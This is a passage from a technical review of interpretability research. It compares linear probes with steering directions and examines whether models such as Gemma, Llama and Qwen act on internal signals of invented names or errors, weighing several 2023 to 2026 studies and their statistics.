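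These results cover only a few concepts. A third concept, whether an answer is "unknown", appears in a separate experiment on abstention. The results also cover only single directions, not sparse autoencoder features or pushes that combine several directions. The truthfulness labels apply to answers supplied by a dataset, so the experiment did not test whether the models could detect their own mistakes. A push can also make the true answer relatively more likely without changing which answer the model gives.

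Even so, the results affect how to interpret failed steering attempts. Kirin pushed Ouro-RLTT along directions taken from probes and found no improvement in its answers, but limits this finding to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tried. If those directions were tilted to cancel noise, the failure would be only weak evidence about whether the model uses the signal. Pushing along the mean difference, with side effects matched, would be a better test, though the model might still use the signal in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

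### Does a good detector steer well?

Earlier comparisons had mostly tested a probe against the mean difference, without trying the directions in between. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) evaluates detection and steering separately. Sadeghi and Becker cite it as finding that a probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when researchers push along them. The mean difference was also one of the strong baselines in *AxBench*, which reports in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

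The tie on detection seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's results, in which the mean difference was a much worse detector. The results may differ partly because the two studies score texts differently. *AxBench* scores every token and keeps the highest score, while Sadeghi and Becker score only the last token. When they applied the *AxBench* scoring method to their probes, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. But they had fitted those probes to last tokens only, so the drop doesn't show that one scoring method is better in general.

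### When the angle depends on the coordinates

The 84-degree angle in the two-number example also depends on the coordinates used for the hidden state. We can replace x with p = x − 9.9y and keep y without losing information, because x = p + 9.9y. The classes still differ by 5 on p and by 0 on y, but p and y are uncorrelated. The mean difference and the best probe now both point along p, so the angle between them is zero.

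If the next layer's weights changed to match the new coordinates, the network would give the same outputs as before. The angle between the probe's weights and Δμ can therefore be 84 degrees or zero while the network's information and behaviour stay the same. In the new coordinates, pushing along the probe's weights changes x and leaves y alone, as adding Δμ does.

At its last step, a language model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for each possible next token. If we multiplied every hidden state by an invertible matrix and changed the token vectors to compensate, those dot products would stay the same, but the angles between hidden states could change. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) therefore argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that ordinary angles may be the wrong measure. They replace the ordinary dot product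 with a "causal inner product", which connects the directions used for probing with those used for steering.

This argument weakens any conclusion based on an angle alone. It doesn't undermine the steering results, because Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in the output and people who steer models do add vectors in the model's own coordinates. But it shows that the push derived from a probe's weights depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas adding Δμ moves one class average to the other in any coordinates.

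The distinction matters when researchers carry directions from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the models' hidden states. To carry a push from model A to model B, they applied the map from A to B. To carry a probe, they used the map from B to A, because B's hidden states must be translated into A's coordinates before A's probe can read them. Probes carried into Gemma this way achieved 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, compared with at most 17% when they were carried the way pushes are.

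Across 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model, probes transferred by the correct rule kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. AUROC has little room to vary near its maximum, which makes the probes look better, and on the d′ scale the mean differences did worse in only 9 of the 12. The maps between models also fitted neutral text better than the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so their poorer fit on those texts may explain some of the lost steering effect.

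## Does a model that recognises a made-up name act on it?

A question about an invented country has no right answer, so the best reply is to decline or point out that the country doesn't exist. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used such questions to compare what a probe can detect with what a model does. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B-it, the 26-layer chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

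They wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and matched them with 50 questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt separated the two sets with a held-out AUROC of 1.000. But Gemma made up answers to about 70% of 100 questions about invented things. This rate depends heavily on the questions. Gemma refused 12 of 20 easy ones, but only 4 of 30 that mentioned plausible-sounding treaties, dates or institutions.

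Galeone and colleagues conclude that Gemma has all the information it needs to refuse, but that this information lies along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that produces refusals.

### What the probe detects

The probe predicts whether the name in a question is invented. Norlandia counts as invented whether Gemma refuses to answer or names a capital, so a probe can score 1.000 even if it can't tell Gemma's refusals from its fabrications. A probe for errors would have to separate the invented names that Gemma accepted from those it declined, and Galeone and colleagues don't report that comparison.

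The probe may not even depend on anything Gemma computes. Each token starts as an embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up before its first layer runs. The length of the name's embedding vector was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. Invented names therefore differ from real ones in their spelling or in how common their fragments are, and a probe could use that difference.

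Galeone and colleagues reply that Gemma's hidden states also separate obscure real things from common ones. The output of one attention head separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. This is good evidence that the signal is graded and does not simply mark names that sound fake. It is weaker evidence against a frequency cue, because obscure names also appear less often in text and the researchers give no embedding result for this comparison.

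A signal that tracks obscurity also predicts error poorly. In a separate test, Gemma correctly answered all 20 questions about obscure real facts, such as the capital of Nauru. If the signal rises for names like Nauru, it rises for questions that Gemma answers correctly.

### Two directions made from words

To compare detection with control, Galeone and colleagues took a direction for each from the vectors Gemma uses to score possible next tokens. Adding the vector for "Unfortunately" to the final hidden state, for example, makes "Unfortunately" a more likely next word.

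- The detection direction is the average vector for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", minus the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The idea is that cautious replies tend to start with words from the first list and confident ones with words from the second.
- The refusal direction is the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

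The two directions were 83 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.12. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02.

The word lists alone could produce a cosine of this size. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the word vectors were equally long and perpendicular to each other, "I" and "The" would each add 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product and "It" would subtract 0.05, for a total of 0.05. The lengths of the two directions would be √(2/5) and √(1/2), so the cosine would be 0.05/0.447, or about 0.11. Real word vectors are not exactly perpendicular, so this doesn't prove that the overlap is the cause. But it weakens one of the paper's main arguments, that four models with different vocabularies all gave cosines between 0.12 and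 0.20, because the researchers used the same word lists for every model.

They also built a detection direction without choosing any words, by taking the mean difference between hidden states for invented and real things. It had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction and only 0.11 with the hand-picked detection direction, although both detection directions detected invented names almost perfectly. So many directions detect invented names, and they can be nearly perpendicular to one another.

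Other work has found the same for single neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trained probes to pick out a few neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict wrong answers. Of the 22 they selected across three datasets, 19 correlated strongly with neurons outside the selection. Switching off nine of them lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If a detector is one of many near-equivalents, its failure to steer a model is weak evidence about the others.

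### The formatting control

Galeone and colleagues contrast invented names with a behaviour that they could both detect and control. When they asked for an answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, Gemma always wrapped the answer in the triple backticks that mark code. It never used the backticks when the prompt also told it not to.

They subtracted the output vector for the backticks from the one for the opening brace of a JSON object. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of response, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers every time without making the answers worse. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

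The contrast with invented names is smaller than it looks, because here the researchers used a single vector both to detect the formatting and to remove the markers. When they instead built a formatting detector from hidden states, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed the markers. Measured this way, the cosine is near zero both for formatting, which is easy to steer, and for the response to invented names, which is not. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge this and reject the cosine as a way to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. This fits the earlier point that angles depend on noise and on the choice of coordinates.

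They propose testing instead whether the direction that changes the behaviour also detects it. The formatting direction does so almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separates invented names from real ones with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

### What the pushes changed

Pushing Gemma along the hand-picked detection direction at layers 20 to 25 cut fabrication on the 100 invented questions from about 70% to about 40%. Under the same push, Gemma refused none of 50 real questions. Pushing along the mean-difference direction made Gemma fabricate more. That direction favoured an unrelated mix of words, and Galeone and colleagues suggest that it reflected differences in how the prompts were built.

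They then tilted the hand-picked detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The new direction is 0.97 times the detection direction plus 0.26 times the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to it. They tried a range of angles on 20 easy questions, picked 15 degrees, and tested that angle on harder questions:

| Invented questions | Refused with no push | Refused with detection direction | Refused with 15-degree rotation |
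|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy ones | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | Not tested | 73% |
| 30 with plausible names or details | 13% | Not tested | 60% |

With the rotated push, Gemma wrongly refused only 1 of 55 real questions, which was about Hieronymus Bosch's *The Garden of Earthly Delights*.

These are large gains, but the hard test compared pushing along the rotated direction only with not pushing. A push of 15 along the rotated direction includes a push of 14.5 along the original one, so the original might have done nearly as well. On the easy questions, the rotation added one refusal out of 20. Pushing only along the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction produced 80% refusals, slightly fewer than pushing along the detection direction. None of these small differences is reliable, and they don't support the claim that Gemma's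 detection direction is a poor way to make it refuse.

Both directions may also work for a simpler reason. They consist of output vectors for words, and the researchers added them in the last six layers. This may just have made Gemma more likely to open with "Unfortunately" or "No", and a refusal naturally follows from either. In that case, the experiment would show that the opening words influence the rest of the reply, but not whether Gemma normally uses any signal about the name.

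The pattern of refusals does suggest that some such signal reaches the output. The researchers applied the same push to every question, yet Gemma refused many more invented questions and hardly any real ones. Even without a push, it refused some of the invented questions in the hard test and none of the 55 real ones. Some difference between the two kinds of question must affect what Gemma writes. It could be recognition of the name, or a well-learned answer such as "Paris" could be strong enough for the push not to change it.

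In the last layer, hidden states for invented names scored higher on the detection direction than those for real names, and the gap was 6.9 times as large as for a typical random direction. Because Gemma uses these same word vectors to score its next word, a higher detection score means, roughly, that it already favours cautious openings more when the name is invented, though often not by enough to change the answer.

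### Llama refuses at a similar angle

Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20, or 78 degrees, but refused every invented question in a set of 15. Galeone and colleagues call the contrast with Gemma a double dissociation. On their reading, Gemma detects made-up names without acting on the detection, while Llama's refusals do not result from detection. In neuropsychology, a double dissociation is when one patient has lost only ability A and another has lost only ability B, which suggests that the two abilities are separate.

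Llama is not a convincing second case. It refused the invented questions and answered the real ones, so it must have some signal that distinguishes them. The researchers concede that this signal must reach Llama's output by a route that their directions don't capture. But reversing the push along the rotated direction made Llama fabricate answers to 80% of the invented questions while leaving its 15 answers to real questions intact, so its refusals are sensitive to this direction despite the angle.

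### Features that change refusal in Gemma

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), an earlier study of the same model, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. These labels depend on what each model has learned, so they reflect its competence more closely than a list of invented names does.

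Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found one feature that is active mostly on known names and another that is active mostly on unknown ones, across all four categories. The clearest features were in the middle layers. To check whether these features just tracked how predictable each token was, they compared the features' activity with token probabilities in ordinary web text and found almost no correlation. On songs released after Gemma 2 2B's training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active 53% of the time and the known-name feature 6%.

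Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led Gemma to invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. The effect may be more symmetrical in other models, since *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering suppressed abstention as easily as it induced abstention.

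The pushes were about twice as long as the hidden state, which is far outside normal operation. At some strengths, Gemma's replies about a little-known player named Leo Barnhorst became erratic. It declined to answer at several settings, called him a footballer at another, and changed his name to Barnhart at higher ones. A removal experiment gives better evidence that Gemma normally uses the unknown-name direction. Ferrando and colleagues altered Gemma's weights so that no layer could write anything along this direction, and refusals fell sharply. Gemma's ordinary refusals thus seem to depend on the direction, although the researchers compared it with random features only for the pushes.

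A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, such as one about lacking access to real-time information. That phrase doesn't show that the model has recognised the name as unfamiliar. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) uses finer categories, separating plain refusals from statements that the thing doesn't exist, expressions of uncertainty and claims of inability.

### Why the two Gemma studies may differ

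The studies intervened at different points in the computation. Attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B retrieve facts from the position of a name, and Ferrando and colleagues found that pushing the unknown-name feature earlier in the network made such heads attend less to the name. The feature can therefore affect an answer by interrupting recall. Galeone and colleagues made their hand-picked push at layers 20 to 25, after much of this retrieval has happened. They also amplified a sparse autoencoder feature from layer 22 that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but refusals did not change. That feature might be a trace of recognition that appears too late to have much effect on the answer.

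One of their side experiments fits this explanation. When they switched off attention from layer 17 onwards, Gemma's refusals of invented questions rose from 60% to 75%, while its accuracy on real questions fell only from 100% to 95%. If the later heads supply material for a made-up answer, removing them should have this effect. However, the sample was small, and switching off so much of a network can have many other effects.

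The strength of the push also matters. Galeone and colleagues pushed by at most about a fifth of the hidden state's length at each layer, roughly a tenth of the relative size Ferrando and colleagues used. A direct test would push along both teams' directions at the same layers and tokens, with equal side effects on unrelated text.

### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could explain why one model refuses and another fabricates. In conversations with a user, a group of features that promote "I can't answer" is active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. The name Michael Jordan activates the suppressing features, so Claude says he plays basketball. Michael Batkin is an unknown name that doesn't activate them, so Claude apologises and says it can't find him. When the researchers artificially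 activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

Two models could share this mechanism and still behave differently. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 1. The score starts at a default value, and a familiar name subtracts 2. If the default is 2, an unfamiliar name scores 2 and a familiar one scores 0, so the model refuses only questions about the unfamiliar name, as Llama does. If the default is 0, the scores are 0 and −2, so the model answers questions about both. A probe for familiarity would work perfectly in both models, and both use the signal in the same way.

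If we add 2 to the total in the model that answers everything, it will refuse unfamiliar names and still answer familiar ones, much as Gemma did under the hand-picked push. On this account, Gemma's recognition is connected to refusal, but its default level of refusal is too low for recognition to determine whether it refuses.

Nobody has established that this is the difference between Gemma and Llama, but a broader comparison is consistent with it. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about non-existent terms and things. Gemma 3 made up answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. Models that abstained more often on non-existent concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones, as they would if their defaults differed. The rate of made-up answers also depended on the question. Across six models, it was 33.4% for questions about what something meant and 16.2% for questions about whether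 it existed. A signal may therefore be strong enough to change one kind of reply but not another.

The default can also shift for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. In a preliminary note, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asking it for the square root of 27. Claude replied that it didn't know, although it answers correctly when it isn't given that role. Features for speaking as a child had increased the activity of the "I don't know" features. These features can therefore be active even when the model has the answer.

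The account of default refusal is incomplete even for Claude. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

The mechanism also fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. For the less familiar researcher Josh Batson, Claude said it could not name a paper. In Karpathy's case, recognition of his name held back the refusal, and that recognition was accurate even though the answer was wrong.

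## Can pushing on an error signal turn wrong answers into right ones?

A question about Norlandia has no right answer, so the best a push can do is make Gemma decline it. Most questions that models get wrong do have a right answer, and several research groups have tried to produce it by pushing on signals that separate success from failure. In the 2026 studies, these pushes corrected few errors and often introduced as many as they corrected. Some of the tests were large enough to rule out a big improvement, but others were so small that a useful gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

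### Why correction needs more than an error flag

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a perfect error flag marks the other 40. If the model abstains on every flagged question, it makes no mistakes on the rest. If it has to answer everything, the flag rules out only its original answer to each flagged question. Guessing among the remaining three options gets about 13 of the 40 right, so accuracy rises to about 73%.

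With two options, ruling out one leaves the right answer. That is why toy network B, which reverses its wrong guesses, could reach 100%.

Real flags also make mistakes. A probe with an AUROC of 0.82 can flag about 60% of wrong answers while flagging 15% of right ones. At those rates, it flags 24 of the 40 wrong answers and 9 of the 60 right ones. If the model abstains on those 33 questions, it gets 51 of the other 67 right, which raises its accuracy on the questions it answers from 60% to 76%. If it guesses again on the 33 instead, it gains 8 right answers and loses 9, so its overall accuracy falls from 60% to 59%.

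A model steered away from its first answer might beat a random guess, because its second choice is often a good one. But a fixed steering vector is the same for every question, so it contains no information about whether the answer to a particular question is B or C. It can help only if the model already has the right answer and the push gives that answer more weight, or if many errors share a cause that a single push can counteract.

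### An early success on popular misconceptions

The best-known positive result comes from Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They fitted probes to a model's attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, chose the heads with the most accurate probes, and pushed those heads' outputs towards the true side while the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

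Applying the same push to every question may work on TruthfulQA because many of the errors there repeat beliefs that are widespread in the training text. A general shift away from popular claims could therefore correct many answers at once. Wrong answers to exam questions need not share a cause in this way.

A later test found a smaller effect. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, pushed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along a truthfulness direction on 417 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy was 48.9% without a push. Pushing raised it by 0.3 to 3.1 points, depending on the strength, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The test was also harder to pass than the original one, because Liu pushed at one layer instead of at selected heads and counted a push as effective only if it changed which option the model chose, whereas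 Sadeghi and Becker counted any push that made a true answer relatively more likely.

Liu cites Da Silva and colleagues (2025), who tested steering on 36 models from 14 families and found that its effects differed substantially from model to model. Success on Alpaca is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would affect Llama or Qwen.

### Missed hazards in medical messages

Deciding whether a medical message describes a hazard is an easier case for correction because it has only two possible answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 cases, 144 with a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 without. Qwen detected 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, and raised 40 false alarms. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

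The researchers then tried four kinds of intervention. For one of them they used Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can switch up or down. On Qwen, they fixed the values of 20 sparse autoencoder features, and they pushed at two layers along the mean difference between detected and missed hazards. (They call the push at layer 22 activation patching, but it adds a fixed direction, so it is steering.)

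| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fix 20 hazard features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
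| Random push, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues report between what Qwen knows and what it does compares two different measures. They subtract the sensitivity of 45%, which is the share of hazards Qwen reports at one cut-off, from the AUROC of 98%, which measures ranking over all cut-offs. Counting ties as half, the AUROC of Qwen's yes-or-no answers is the average of its 45% sensitivity and the 84% of benign cases it passed, or about 65%. Comparing the two AUROCs gives a gap of about 33 points.

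Even that may be too large because of how the researchers scored the replies. Their software looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice in the third person, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. With a broader list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 73%, and the number of hazards it missed fell from 79 to 39.

#### What the 98% probe detects

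The probe's labels mark whether the message contains a hazard, not whether Qwen is about to make a mistake, so the probe could score perfectly even if Qwen got everything right or everything wrong. A direction for the mistake itself would have to separate the hazards Qwen missed from those it detected. The mean difference did this with an AUROC of 0.81, but the researchers appear to have calculated and scored it on the same 144 cases, which tends to inflate the result.

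The probe might also have learned where each case came from. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The physician-written cases include 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, so a classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues don't report the AUROC within each set, but simple counting gives a lower limit. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misorders about 660 of those pairs. The physicians' set contains 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all the mistakes fell there, the probe would still order about 93% of them correctly, so it must detect more than the source. For the real messages, which have only 12 hazards and 2,256 pairs, the same calculation guarantees only 71%. (Both limits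 are approximate, since the 0.982 comes from five rounds of cross-validation.)

The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at Qwen's first layer, using hidden states averaged over the whole input. At that depth, the average probably reflects little more than which words the message contains. A message that mentions an overdose is easy to classify from its vocabulary, so we would learn more from the probe's success about the message than about Qwen's judgement of it.

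#### What the pushes achieved

Pushing at strength 10 partly worked. It corrected 19 missed hazards but lost 4 detected ones, which raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 56%. If a push were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. The net gain rose from 0 hazards at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, so a stronger push might have corrected more.

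It is harder to tell whether Qwen became better at triage. Basu and colleagues don't say how many false alarms the push caused, and a push that made Qwen raise more alarms, whether or not there was a hazard, would also recover missed hazards. Some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording, since about half of the 79 "misses" disappeared when replies were scored with the broader list of phrases. The researchers argue that this scoring problem affects replies with and without a push equally. But if a push led Qwen to write "call your doctor" instead of giving the same advice to the coordinator, that would count as a correction.

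The random control is also incomplete, because the researchers ran out of computing time before trying a random push at strength 10, where they got their best result. At strength 5, the push gained a net 10 hazards and a random push lost 6, which suggests that the direction matters.

The other two interventions are less informative. Setting concepts to zero in Steerling changed many answers, but setting random concepts to zero changed at least as many, and in both cases about as many answers became right as became wrong. Running a model twice with random sampling would produce the same pattern, and the researchers sampled their baseline answers at random. In the sparse autoencoder test, no case changed category, even under a random control. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. However, the method replaced Qwen's hidden states with the autoencoder's approximation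 of them, which would normally affect at least a few borderline replies. Without a demonstration that the same code could change some other behaviour, a software fault could also explain the result.

### Exam questions that the model usually gets right

Liu studied errors that ought to be easier to correct, because the model usually avoids them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote ten reasoned answers to each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset. If at least six of the ten were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", a term that here describes only the pattern of results and not what happened inside the model. On these questions, a push would only need to make Llama more reliable at giving an answer it can already produce.

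The signal for overthinking is weak. A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always choosing "other" would be right 66.7% of the time. The abstract calls the 71.6% "balanced accuracy", the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The body of the paper gives 62.3% for that measure, because the probe recognised 90% of other errors but only 34% of overthinking errors.

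The same mix-up makes the signal seem to grow more during the answer than it does. Liu compares the 71.6% with 54.4% at the end of the question and concludes that the probe detects something that arises as Llama writes. But 54.4% is a balanced accuracy, so it should be compared with the balanced figure of 62.3%, which makes the increase about 8 points instead of 17. A separate probe distinguished correct answers from overthinking errors with 81.5% accuracy, and that distinction is closer to the one needed to correct answers by pushing on the signal.

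Liu then tried 29 ways of steering Llama on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. They included mean differences, probe weights, pushes at up to five layers, directions taken from the end of the question, and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably raised accuracy. Pushes tailored to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. A push along the direction common to all types of error lowered it by 12.1 points.

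This null result is more informative than the one from the sparse autoencoder, because the pushes did affect Llama. They changed 38% to 56% of its answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail. Liu also tested the same code by pushing on refusal. On 50 borderline requests, Llama refused 4 without a push and as many as 9 with one. The effect was modest and on a different kind of behaviour, but it shows that the code worked.

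Correcting every overthinking error would have raised accuracy by at most roughly 10 points, because about a third of Llama's answers were wrong and overthinking accounted for 31% of the wrong answers in the training questions. The possible gain was probably smaller in the main test. Liu collected the errors with a high level of randomness in sampling but tested the pushes with a low one, at which Llama gets most overthinking questions right anyway. This difference doesn't seem to have hidden a benefit, since the push lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when Liu tested 300 questions at the original level of randomness.

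#### Entanglement or use?

Liu also erased the mean difference between correct answers and overthinking errors from the hidden states at layer 16. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 177 answers going from right to wrong and 131 from wrong to right. On a subset of 300 questions, the same erasure lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 at worst. Liu explains in a footnote that the method was a simpler projection than LEACE, which the abstract names, and that full LEACE remains untested.

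Liu interprets the loss as entanglement, meaning that the direction overlaps with computation Llama needs to answer the question, so pushing along it would do damage that cancels any benefit. As evidence, Liu reports that 88% of the direction, measured by squared length, lies along an axis it shares with other types of error. This shows that overthinking looks much like any other failure in the hidden states, but not that the shared axis is part of how Llama works out an answer.

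The loss could equally mean that Llama uses the signal. The same pattern appeared in toy network B, which does use its error signal. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy, and no fixed push raised it. If Llama rechecked a step whenever some signal indicated that its reasoning was going badly, erasing that signal would lower accuracy, and adding a constant to it would not help. Liu accepts that the direction may be necessary for correct reasoning and that the data cannot show which of the two accounts is right.

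More specific tests could help distinguish the two explanations. If Llama uses the signal as a sign of error, erasing it should make Llama recheck or revise wrong reasoning less often. If the problem is entanglement, erasing the signal should also hurt performance on tasks that don't require noticing mistakes. Erasing random directions would be an easy control. When Liu tried a second projection, which adjusts for how much the hidden states vary in each direction, the loss shrank to 2.1 points and was not statistically significant. Entanglement predicts this smaller loss, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the losses differ.

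#### What did raise accuracy

A small trained network did better than any fixed push. Liu trained it to move overthinking states towards the average correct state, and it calculated a different change for each of Llama's hidden states at layer 16. It corrected 140 answers and broke 104, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). This fits the argument that a fixed vector contains too little information. But it is one positive result among dozens of tests, and Liu did not compare the network with one trained on shuffled labels.

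Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. This corrects every overthinking error, because those are defined as errors on questions where most samples are right. Llama could therefore produce the correct answer to these questions, but this method used ten times as much compute.

The probes were also useful for abstention. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty measures. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers that the probe scored highest, accuracy was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. An AUROC of 0.610 is low, but a rough ranking is enough for abstention, and mistakenly withholding a correct answer loses that answer without creating a new error.

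### Reasoning puzzles, looped models and computer programs

One reason steering might fail is that researchers push in the wrong place or at the wrong moment. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched for the right place and moment in a model of 3 million parameters, small enough to test many places in the network. They trained the model to combine six numbers into a target number, write out each step, and go back when it reached a dead end. By the end of its reasoning, probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether its final answer would be correct.

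The researchers pushed at different steps and in different parts of the network, using three kinds of direction: probe weights, mean differences, and vectors optimised to make correct final answers more likely. In the tests on attention heads, no push corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and those that corrected 5 broke 3 or 4 others. More frequent pushes mainly broke more answers. The pushes did affect the reasoning, changing its length and how often the model went back a step.

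A general push towards "correct" uses the same fixed direction for every puzzle, so it can't specify the useful next step, which might be to multiply 10 by 50 in one puzzle and to subtract 3 from 75 in another.

Nwadike and colleagues also label each step by whether the target can still be reached, but their example of a dead end is wrong. The numbers left are 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, and the target is 425, which equals 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10). The mistake may affect only that example. The results for final answers do not depend on these labels, because scoring a final answer only requires checking whether the model's expression equals the target.

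Kirin pushed on the looped model Ouro-RLTT without success, using seven ways of choosing a direction, including probe weights, mean differences and three small trained networks. One of the networks was trained with a reward for success. Its reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random push of the same size.

Kirin's directions came from older probes, not from the one that predicted errors before the model stated an answer, so the experiment didn't test pushing on that earlier signal. The hidden states at that stage also contained information about which option was correct. That information is a better target than a general signal of success or error because it is more specific and closer to what correction requires, though a probe's ability to read it doesn't mean the model could easily use it.

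An ordinary language model can't revise words it has already written, but a diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over several rounds, so much of the text can still change when an error signal appears. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested six diffusion models on programming tasks. It compared passing and failing attempts at the same task to hold difficulty constant, and the probes' peak AUROCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. In one model, DiffuCoder-7B, a probe also distinguished programs that differed by a small edit, such as "<=" instead of "<", with an AUROC of 0.67.

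DiffuCoder solved 15 of 30 tasks without a push and 14 with a push towards passing. The reverse push lowered this to 5, while random pushes of the same length left it at 14 or 15, so DiffuCoder's output is more sensitive to this direction than to a random one. But the reverse push also reduced the number of programs that compiled from 26 to 16, so much of the damage was malformed code. We wouldn't expect that if the push had only made the model classify bad programs as good.

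Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general "failing" signal has too little detail to repair a program. One program may need a different boundary condition and another a new algorithm, but both count as failures when researchers calculate the mean difference. Breaking a program doesn't require such detail, which could explain why pushing one way did harm but pushing the other way didn't help.

### Which results are nulls, and which are too small to tell?

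A test with 30 tasks can easily miss a gain of 10 percentage points, or three more solved tasks. The ranges below show which true effects are reasonably compatible with each result. The ranges for Liu's push and for Kirin come from the papers, and the others are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Study | Intervention | Cases | Net change (points) | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
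| Basu and colleagues | Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 144 hazards | +10 | +4 to +17 |
| Liu | Push tailored to the type of error | 1,273 questions | −0.2 | −2.8 to +2.4 |
| Liu | Trained network | 1,273 questions | +2.8 | +0.4 to +5.2 |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Optimised push on attention heads | 256 puzzles | +0.8 | −1.4 to +2.9 |
| Kirin | Model trained to respond to a push | 90 questions | +0.8 | −3.6 to +5.0 |
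| Miglani and colleagues | Push towards passing | 30 tasks | −3 | −29 to +22 |

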